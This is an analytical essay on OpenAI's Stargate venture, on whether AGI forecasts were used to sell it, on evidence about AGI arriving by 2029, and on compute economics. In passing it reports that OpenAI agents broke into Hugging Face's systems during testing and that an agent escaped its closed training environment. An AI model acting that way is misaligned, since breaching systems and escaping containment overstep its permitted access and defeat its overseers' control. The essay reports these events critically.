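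In February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. It cited three people involved in what it called a "shelved idea". Chen reported in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* that the partners could not agree on leadership, structure or financial responsibility. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment. They had apparently not even turned the division of roles they announced in January 2025 into a working agreement.

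The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* reports that OpenAI then dropped its plans to build and own data centres, chose to rent from large cloud companies instead, and reorganised the team in charge of Stargate. In April the Financial Times concluded that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to a Tom's Hardware summary republished by EMSNow. OpenAI described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy" and did not claim that the venture was still active.

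A person familiar with one of the later deals told the Financial Times that some partners felt "let down and misled by OpenAI". OpenAI had just raised $110 billion from investors, more than any Silicon Valley company before it, but another source still preferred Microsoft, OpenAI's former patron, as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy".

The evidence supports a narrower charge than Musk's. The partners had not secured the $500 billion when they announced it, and probably not the first $100 billion either. But a lack of cash does not fully explain why the joint venture stalled, because SoftBank found $30 billion for OpenAI's shares while putting very little into Stargate. The partners also disagreed about who would own and control the sites, which would have delayed the venture even if it had had more money. The two problems made each other worse, since lenders could not assess the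 project until the partners agreed on who would own it.

Later deals have continued to bypass the joint venture. In November 2026 Oracle said that its own contract with OpenAI was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). SoftBank and OpenAI are working together again, but as landlord and tenant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an August agreement for a campus in Ohio as large as the whole original plan. The deal came with a guarantee from Nvidia (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*), so OpenAI was still relying on a stronger company's credit.

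## The case that AGI forecasts were used to sell the project

The partners had announced $500 billion without having raised it, so Stargate depended on other people believing in it. Critics argue that the executives used the AGI forecast to persuade them. Their argument, which draws on several writers, has four parts. Altman and Son gain if people think AGI is near. The term has no agreed meaning, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The deadline matched the president's time in office. Finally, people who accept the forecast start to see ordinary questions about returns, electricity and water as obstacles to a national mission.

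### What the executives stood to gain

In 2019 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He replied that the company had no revenue and no idea how it might get any, but had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find them a return. Brian Merchant recounts this in *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. He argues that talk of AGI took the place of a business model and helped OpenAI attract investment, corporate customers and staff. The term "artificial intelligence" has a similar history. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had coined it while "trying to get money for a summer study in 1956".

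By 2025 OpenAI had plenty of customers, but it was still making heavy losses and wanted far more computing power. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into the infrastructure the leading AI companies need. The AI Now Institute, which published the report, calls this a "market-preserving function". The description fits Stargate's two lead partners well, since OpenAI would get the computers and SoftBank was buying OpenAI shares whose value depended on what people expected of the company.

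### A vague term with a firm date

The day after the White House event, Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*, pointed out that the investment had "zero guarantee of return" and that AGI had no agreed definition. She contrasted Stargate with technology companies' earlier spending on cloud computing, which had a clear business case and took more than a decade. She also quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, who complained that nobody had described what life with AGI would be like for most people.

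Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and inequality, and Emily Bender, a linguist, open *The Myth of AGI* (2025) with Son's words at the White House. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it, and that the vagueness helps executives avoid accountability. OpenAI's shifting definitions, including the profit-based one in its Microsoft contract, lend this some support.

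Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves calls the pattern "deep hype" in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Unlike ordinary hype, which is short-lived because people soon see whether the product works, deep hype attaches to promises too large and distant for anyone to check in the present. Belsunces argues that AGI's promoters describe it as imminent when they want investment and as distant when somebody might hold them to account, and that changes in their predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. The paper is theoretical and based on public statements, so it can identify a pattern in what executives said but cannot establish why they said it.

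Altman's forecast does not fit the theory neatly. His written testimony to the Senate gave a deadline of January 2029, which someone who wanted a promise that nobody could check would probably have left out. The date makes the forecast easier to test, even with a loose definition of AGI.

### The president's term as a deadline

In a phone call in January 2025, Altman appealed to Trump's "love of a big story and of a big deal", as Kang and Metz put it. Trump would still be in office to announce a breakthrough that came before January 2029, but not one that came in 2030.

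In May 2024, Altman told students at Stanford that he did not care whether OpenAI spent $500 million a year or $50 billion, because "we're making AGI", but he would not predict how long it would take, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost* (Hetzner, 2024). Published accounts of the document that OpenAI gave the Biden White House that autumn do not mention a date either. Altman gave a date four months later, when a new president was about to take office.

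Altman's forecast could have matched Trump's term for innocent reasons. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, after his Stanford talk, which gave him a reason to be more definite. "During this president's term" was also a natural way to say "within four years" in January 2025, and he said it to Bloomberg before he said it to Trump. The match justifies some suspicion, but on its own it is weak evidence.

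### Ordinary questions and a national mission

The AI Now Institute says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who argued that people were not organised to solve climate change and that AGI had the best chance of doing so. On that reasoning, the emissions from data centres become a reason to build more of them. Earlier promoters of technical fixes had to explain how their product would solve the problem, whereas promoters of AGI can say that it will find the solution once it is built.

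The same reasoning can be used to dismiss concerns about money and water. An economic critique published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes the United States as "betting the economy" on reaching AGI with ever more chips, power and cooling water. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Goldman that resources were going into a "nebulously defined" goal instead of crises that existing technology could help to solve. In a poll of AI researchers reported by Tech Policy Press, 77% said they would rather work on systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

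Appeals to national security make such a goal even harder to question. A Lawfare essay on an earlier forecast that superintelligence was near warned that with so little time left, governments "can justify nearly anything" to reach it first. The AI Now Institute cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme did not meet its own goals. Taxpayers bore that loss, but Stargate's backers presented their project as a private investment, so the comparison applies mainly to the public support OpenAI requested.

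It is less clear that AGI was the part of the argument that silenced objections. In an August 2025 post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI had been wrong. Yet by January 2026 he was equating calls for more safety measures with deliberately abandoning the race for AI dominance, according to Fortune (2026). Critics describe this kind of dismissal, but Sacks based his on competition with China, and his argument did not depend on a sudden leap to AGI.

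### What an interested party can still be right about

If an executive benefits when investors believe a forecast, that is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make the forecast false. An oil company also benefits when investors believe it will find oil, and some of these companies do find it.

Altman's belief in AGI is also much older than his interest in Trump. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he proposed an AI laboratory to Elon Musk, arguing that somebody was going to build AI and it would be good if Google were not first. Merchant, who quotes both messages, suspects that rivalry with Google was a large part of the motive, but he sees no reason to doubt that Altman was sincere in 2019 about asking a machine for a business plan. In Stratechery's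 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says he already believed in building AGI before he helped found OpenAI.

His colleagues talked in similar terms when they were not addressing investors. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2024, a month before the election, Son had told business audiences that AGI was two to three years away, so neither man invented his belief for Trump's benefit.

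They also committed their companies' money, which suggests they believed what they said. But SoftBank's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is evidence of confidence in the company's value, not in any particular date for AGI, and it gave Son a stronger reason to promote the company. Very little of the money had gone into Stargate itself by August 2025.

Altman has sometimes spoken against his commercial interest, including by announcing delays. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, he said that from then on the company would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". But Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), which reports the remark, also quotes him telling important customers at a preview of the Astra model that he expected it to invent things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

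The NonZero Newsletter suspected that AI companies exaggerated the Chinese threat for lobbying purposes, but admitted that it could not know Altman's motives. It suggested checking whether the companies that talked most about China also lobbied hardest. This test would not show whether a company was exaggerating, because one that sincerely feared China would lobby hard too. The same problem arises with AGI forecasts.

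The contrast between Altman's forecast to Trump and the "100x" warning he gave his followers three days later is more useful evidence. Both could be sincere, but he chose what to emphasise for each audience. The record therefore gives more support to the charge that he tailored the forecast than to the charge that he made it up.

### Whether Stargate needed the forecast

In the written announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank put American leadership, jobs, economic benefits and national security in the first paragraph. They mentioned AGI once, near the end, saying they looked forward to developing it, and gave no date for its arrival. Anyone who read only that text could have supported Stargate without an opinion about when AGI would arrive.

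Other companies were planning to spend on a similar scale. Stargate's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in one fiscal year, and SiliconANGLE reported in the week of the announcement that Meta would invest more than $60 billion. Together, the two plans exceeded Stargate's yearly average.

The companies may have had different reasons for spending. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, thought Microsoft and Amazon were building mainly so that more customers could use the AI that already existed. He thought only the pursuit of AGI could explain the spending by Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Cahn inferred these motives from the size of the investments. The inference is doubtful for Oracle, which had a simpler reason to build because OpenAI had agreed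 to rent the computers. Still, Microsoft's example suggests that a company could spend more than half as much as Stargate's yearly average without relying on AGI.

Cahn's best-known claim is that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. He wrote this in October 2025, when people in the industry were discussing data centres totalling 100 or even 250 GW. The plan for Stargate was 10 GW, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

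OpenAI has also justified buying more compute by demand alone. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 podcast interview, Brockman recalls that when someone asked how much compute the company should buy, he answered "all of it", because OpenAI would never keep up with demand. This claim serves OpenAI's interests as well as the AGI forecast does, but outsiders can compare it with sales. ChatGPT was bringing in just over $12 billion a year when Cahn wrote, about a tenth of Stargate's average annual spending. To justify the plan, OpenAI needed investors to expect enormous growth. AGI was one reason to expect it, though a popular product that kept improving could have been another.

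### The president, investors and the public

The evidence that the forecast influenced Trump is the phone call and his launch of Stargate four days later. But Altman and his partners also gave him a huge deal to announce and the credit for it. Either would have appealed to Trump without a forecast about AGI, and he did not mention AGI at the event.

Trump's advisers later defined the national goal without reference to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that the race with China was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A demonstration did change the administration's mind about AI safety. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials began to consider safety standards for new models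 in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos proved good at finding ways to break into computer systems. They also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

The evidence that AGI forecasts helped sell the project is strongest for investors, because SoftBank itself gave AGI as a reason for putting more money into OpenAI and for building Stargate. Lenders were harder to convince. They preferred Oracle as a tenant, which would be odd if they expected OpenAI to own the most valuable technology in history by 2029. Even a small chance of AGI can matter to a shareholder, who could make a fortune from it, while a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the borrower does.

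Ordinary stock market investors may not have known that they were betting on AGI. Cahn suspected that Wall Street had not "fully woken up" to how uncertain researchers were about turning more compute into better AI. If he was right, many people financed the boom without being persuaded by the forecast, but they would still share any losses. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) warned that if the AI companies fell short, share prices and the debt markets that finance data centres could suffer, with effects on the wider economy.

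There is little sign that the forecast won over the public. By November 2025, Sacks was blaming people's dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). A year later, after the midterm elections, a Fortune headline described "the one town in America that defied election trends" by voting for data centres.

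## Whether AGI is on course to arrive by January 2029

In early December 2026, the presidential term had about 25 months left. Altman had not withdrawn the forecast he gave the Senate in May 2025, but he had become less willing to forecast "AGI" at all. Meanwhile, the evidence that AI might reach AGI before the term ended had grown much stronger.

### What Altman and Son said after the Senate hearing

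Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals defined it in different ways. He had acknowledged the same problem three months earlier, when he called the term weakly defined but still told senators he was confident about the date.

In his September 2025 interview with Die Welt, Altman pointed to 2030 for AI that does more than match people, so the later date does not mean he had delayed his AGI forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, quotes him on models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". Altman also thought that "in another couple of years" AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and he was ready to call that superintelligence. He could imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very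 distant future".

In October 2025 OpenAI set two more specific targets: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, the company wanted to define the second target "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". March 2028 is ten months before the term ends, so OpenAI kept roughly to Altman's timetable but changed what it promised.

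Altman spoke about AGI again in 2026, but not consistently. He told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," and a few days later called this a "spiritual statement, not a literal one". techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of an item from The Verge, adds that he thought AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports his prediction that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, three weeks before the term ends.

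By late summer Altman had apparently brought the date forward by two years. On 26 August, Time published Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, based on extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) that Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI in a long interview released the same day. The outlet linked this to OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, by the blogger Hermes (2026), reports that within days Altman told a podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term".

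On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations, and its president, Greg Brockman, announced the beginning of the AGI era. When reporters asked whether Astra could be the model that heralded AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The company came close to declaring AGI, but its claim cannot be tested because an "era" has no threshold.

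By December Altman was talking mainly about what lies beyond AGI. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he predicted OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. In a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also told his hosts he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. In May 2025 he had been confident about what would happen by the third week of January 2029. The two statements are compatible because his new uncertainty was about how much smarter than people AI would become and what it could then do, not about whether it would match them.

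Son's interest had also shifted to superintelligence. Reuters reported in June 2025 that he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest provider of platforms for it within ten years. The deadline in his last dated forecast for AGI, made in February 2025, has passed or is about to, depending on the day he was counting from, and nobody has shown that a machine ten times as clever as people exists.

### Task length as a measure of progress

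The most widely cited evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They summarised each model's results as a "50% time horizon", the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

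In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. By the start of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure discussed in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the measure's designers. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

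This is faster than when Altman testified. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new estimate is about 110 days, or 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The new estimate still implies tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown had appeared by November.

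If the recent trend continued, the horizon would double just over seven times in the 26 months from 20 November 2026 to 20 January 2029, rising from 27 hours to about 4,000, or roughly two years of one person's work. If growth fell back to the historical pace of one doubling every 210 days, the horizon would reach only about 370 hours, or nine working weeks. An AI that can take on a two-year project looks much more like a colleague than one that needs a new assignment every couple of months, so a lot depends on whether the recent pace holds.

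The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62. On the current trend, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend itself.

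A more serious limitation is that the 27-hour figure covers only tasks whose answers can be checked. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check each answer and reward the correct ones. It is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

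### AI research done by AI

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its target of building an automated research intern. OpenAI set the target, defined "intern" and judged the result itself, so its later figures on actual tasks are more informative.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so staff evidently found the agents useful even though they needed help with or failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour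 tasks.

The March 2028 target was then 17 months away. The success rate had doubled in seven months, and another doubling would bring it to 92%, but it covered only jobs that take half a day or less. Researchers also have to choose which half-day jobs are worth doing, and results from METR's judgement tasks suggest that models are weak at this.

Evidence from Anthropic is more dramatic but harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of reports that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company. METR had unusual access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine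 it.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, concludes from the study that AI is closer to automating AI research than he had realised and is moving towards it faster. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow them down. Altman's Senate forecast depends only on the first conclusion, but Son's expectations about superintelligence depend on progress continuing to accelerate.

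### The mathematics results of 2026

Altman told the Senate that AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026. These breakthroughs did come, but mainly in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which need no experiments.

OpenAI announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for a computer. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made headway on about 9% of them, which no mathematician could have matched across so many specialities.

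Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many researchers had used to show that other problems were hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described OpenAI's machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, and one of its internal models had found the central algorithm without human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

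These results rule out the objection, still reasonable in January 2025, that language models could only recombine what people had already worked out. They are weaker evidence that AI can do most jobs, because mathematics is the field where correct answers are easiest to verify and so where current training methods should work best. Medicine has moved more slowly. Sanders notes that a drug found with generative AI began a 52-week trial with 320 patients in September, and a better model would not shorten that trial.

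### Current forecasts

Several well-known forecasters now expect some form of AGI within the presidential term. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, all the contributors thought AI would probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor who expected this soonest had given only even odds that it would happen before 2029. They also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is a stricter standard than the one in OpenAI's Charter, and the deadline is more than a year before Altman's.

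Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard. His "Minimal AGI" is an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, without matching the best of them. Digg reported in November 2026 that he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected AGI within two to three years. Two years would be October 2028, before Altman's January 2029 deadline, and three would be October 2029, after it. On Hassabis's definition, the deadline has close to an even chance of being met.

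These forecasts are not three independent confirmations. Legg and Hassabis work for a competitor of OpenAI that also benefits if people expect AGI soon. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, and outsiders can see little of the evidence for such estimates. Still, in January 2025 Altman said only that AGI would "probably" come within the term, and by late 2026 that view was close to the middle of opinion, at least among people who study AI timelines closely. Hassabis, however, did not go as far as "confident".

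### The sceptics' arguments in 2026

Some sceptics accept the measurements but object to the conclusions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, because the chart compares models with people on software engineering. METR has partly addressed this objection by testing other skills in its judgement tasks, and the results so far support the objection. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

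In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that no scale of AI ability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does. A model whose time horizon has doubled may be much more capable or only slightly more capable. Lewis is right that nobody can therefore read the date of AGI off an exponential curve, but a forecast about a threshold does not need such a scale. An employer can see whether a model can do an accountant's job without knowing how much better it is than another model.

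Other critics think the whole approach will fail. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reported that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end and wanted new designs. The autumn's mathematical results make it hard to maintain that language models are a dead end for difficult reasoning, though the critics may still be right about learning on the job or coping with unfamiliar situations.

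An episode in August shows how hard such abilities are to test. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, and pointed to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar video games without telling it the rules or the goal. 新智元 explains that Nvidia had used Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% alone, and added a lasting memory and a second program that stepped in when the first kept repeating itself without making progress. François Chollet, the test's creator, replied within hours that Nvidia had solved only the public practice games. The score therefore did not show that the system could handle games its developers had never seen. Even so, the score rose from about 30% to 100% without any change to the model, which suggests that a model tested alone may look less capable than it would with better software around it.

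### A deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has now called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he did so on the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. That month the company also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

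On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. A limit set well above human ability would not affect the Senate forecast. But in the December podcast Altman said he also wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and those could delay AGI.

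Suppose developers waited 90 days, the longest wait in Amodei's November proposal, before using each much stronger model to build the next. Four such waits before January 2029 would delay developers by about a year if all progress stopped during them. On METR's trend, horizons would then reach about 400 hours by the deadline instead of 4,000. The real delay would be shorter because people would keep working during the waits, but a policy Altman has come to support could still make his forecast fail.

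### Scoring the Senate claim under three definitions

The table scores Altman's Senate forecast against the definition he gave in his testimony, the one in OpenAI's Charter and the one Hassabis uses.

| Definition of AGI | Position in December 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony: tackles increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields | Arguably met | Agreement on a list of fields, and a comparison with ordinary professionals in each |
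| OpenAI Charter: highly autonomous, and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not met; open for 2029 | Trials in which AI works unsupervised and beats experienced staff in jobs that account for more than half of all wages |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Not met; open for 2029 | A long search by independent testers that finds no kind of thinking people can do and the AI cannot |

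Under the testimony's definition, the case rests on programming, mathematics, theoretical computer science and cybersecurity. METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its programming and optimisation tasks. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without a person directing each step, and the mathematics is well above human level. Altman could fairly say that he has already been proved right, even if someone objects that these four fields are closely related and are not "many", because the testimony does not require most fields or any particular one. However, the standard is so low that he could have made a weaker version of this case in May 2025, which limits the credit he deserves for the forecast.

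Current AI meets neither requirement of the Charter's definition. An agent that completes 46% of half-day research tasks without help is not yet highly autonomous, even in AI research, where OpenAI has strong reason to make its agents work. Nor has anyone shown that AI outperforms people at most paid work. Altman described a future in which AI does 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks, which would still fall short of "most". If OpenAI builds its automated researcher by March 2028, that will cover one occupation and leave ten months to cover the others before January 2029.

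A system fails to meet Hassabis's definition if it has even one lasting gap, and METR's test designers have found at least one. His standard is easier than the Charter's in one respect, because it excludes physical work, which the Charter may include. Hassabis has also proposed a more specific test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass it, so failure would not show that a system lacked ordinary human abilities. A pass would be strong evidence that AI can originate a scientific theory, though the same system might still be unable to design a test that METR's staff could use.

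## Whether AGI requires a buildout of this size and speed

Even if AGI is on course to arrive by January 2029, it may not require $500 billion of data centres. SoftBank and OpenAI said that AGI required massive computing power but did not estimate how much. The closest thing to an explanation is three "scaling principles" that Lehane used in his case for outpacing China and Altman repeated to the Senate in May 2025: intelligence grows with the log of resources, the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and models take less and less time to improve.

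Altman added to the first principle the claim that the value to society of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". This was the third observation in his February essay *Three Observations*, where he drew a conclusion from it that he left out of the testimony: "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

### What another $400 billion would buy

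If intelligence grows with the base-10 logarithm of resources, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from $100 billion to $1 trillion would add as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, at a hundred times the price. Stargate's partners promised $100 billion immediately and $500 billion in total over four years. The log of five is about 0.7, so the last $400 billion would add about 70% as much intelligence as a tenfold increase, assuming that prices stay the same and all the money goes into making models better.

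Altman did not say how much a step is worth, but OpenAI's history gives a rough idea. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the company has usually raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so the last $400 billion would buy about a third of a generation.

The plan looks larger when compared with OpenAI's computing capacity just before the project began. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that capacity at about 0.6 GW at the end of 2024. Ten gigawatts is 17 times as much, or 1.2 tenfold steps, and newer chips that do more work per watt would add to that. If AGI was one step beyond the models of early 2025, Stargate was about the right size. If it was four steps beyond them, 10 GW would fall far short without better methods. Nobody knows how many steps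 were needed, so the $500 billion figure can't be derived from the formula.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a better case for spending on this scale. It calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" and projects that, if existing trends continue, the largest models of 2030 would need about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025 and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But this is a projection of what developers would spend, and AGI might need less or more. The projection is also for 2030, after the presidential term ends.

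The logarithm alone is a reason not to spend so much, since each step costs ten times as much as the last. The case for spending therefore depends on the claim about value. If every step multiplied the value of AI by ten, value would rise in proportion to spending, and the fifth $100 billion would add as much value as the first. If every step only tripled it, five times the money would produce about 2.2 times the value. Altman gave no measurements of this multiplier, but his conclusion about investment depends on it growing past ten, after which each extra dollar adds more value than the one before.

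### Why waiting looks cheap

Altman's second principle makes the speed of the buildout harder to justify. Epoch AI estimates that costs are falling even faster than he does. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Ten days after the Stargate announcement, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

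If the price of using a given level of AI falls 13-fold a year, a buyer with no deadline would wait, because in seven and a half months $100 billion would buy as much use as $500 billion buys today. At Altman's figure of tenfold a year, the wait would be about eight and a half months.

These figures, however, are for using models, not training them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that what he called the cost curve had historically fallen about fourfold a year, and he applied that rate to training costs, Data Center Dynamics reports. At that rate, $100 billion would buy in 14 months what $500 billion buys today. But the price of a given level of ability can fall only after a model has reached that level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but that much of the progress at the top had come from models that cost more to run.

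The fall in AI prices also overstates how much a buyer saves by delaying a chip purchase. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing power. Taken as compound rates, this implies that the price of computing power falls by only about a third a year, so it would take nearly four years before $100 billion could buy what $500 billion buys now. Most of the rest of the fall in AI prices presumably comes from competition and from better models and software, which also let a company do more with chips it already owns. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability, since its price falls 75-fold a year at first but less than fivefold a year two years later.

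Delaying the buildout therefore has little downside for someone who wants to use today's AI, and more for someone who wants to build a better one. The downside becomes large if a rival might reach AGI first, as the argument about a race with China assumes, or if customers would pay for the computers now.

### DeepSeek and the price of catching up

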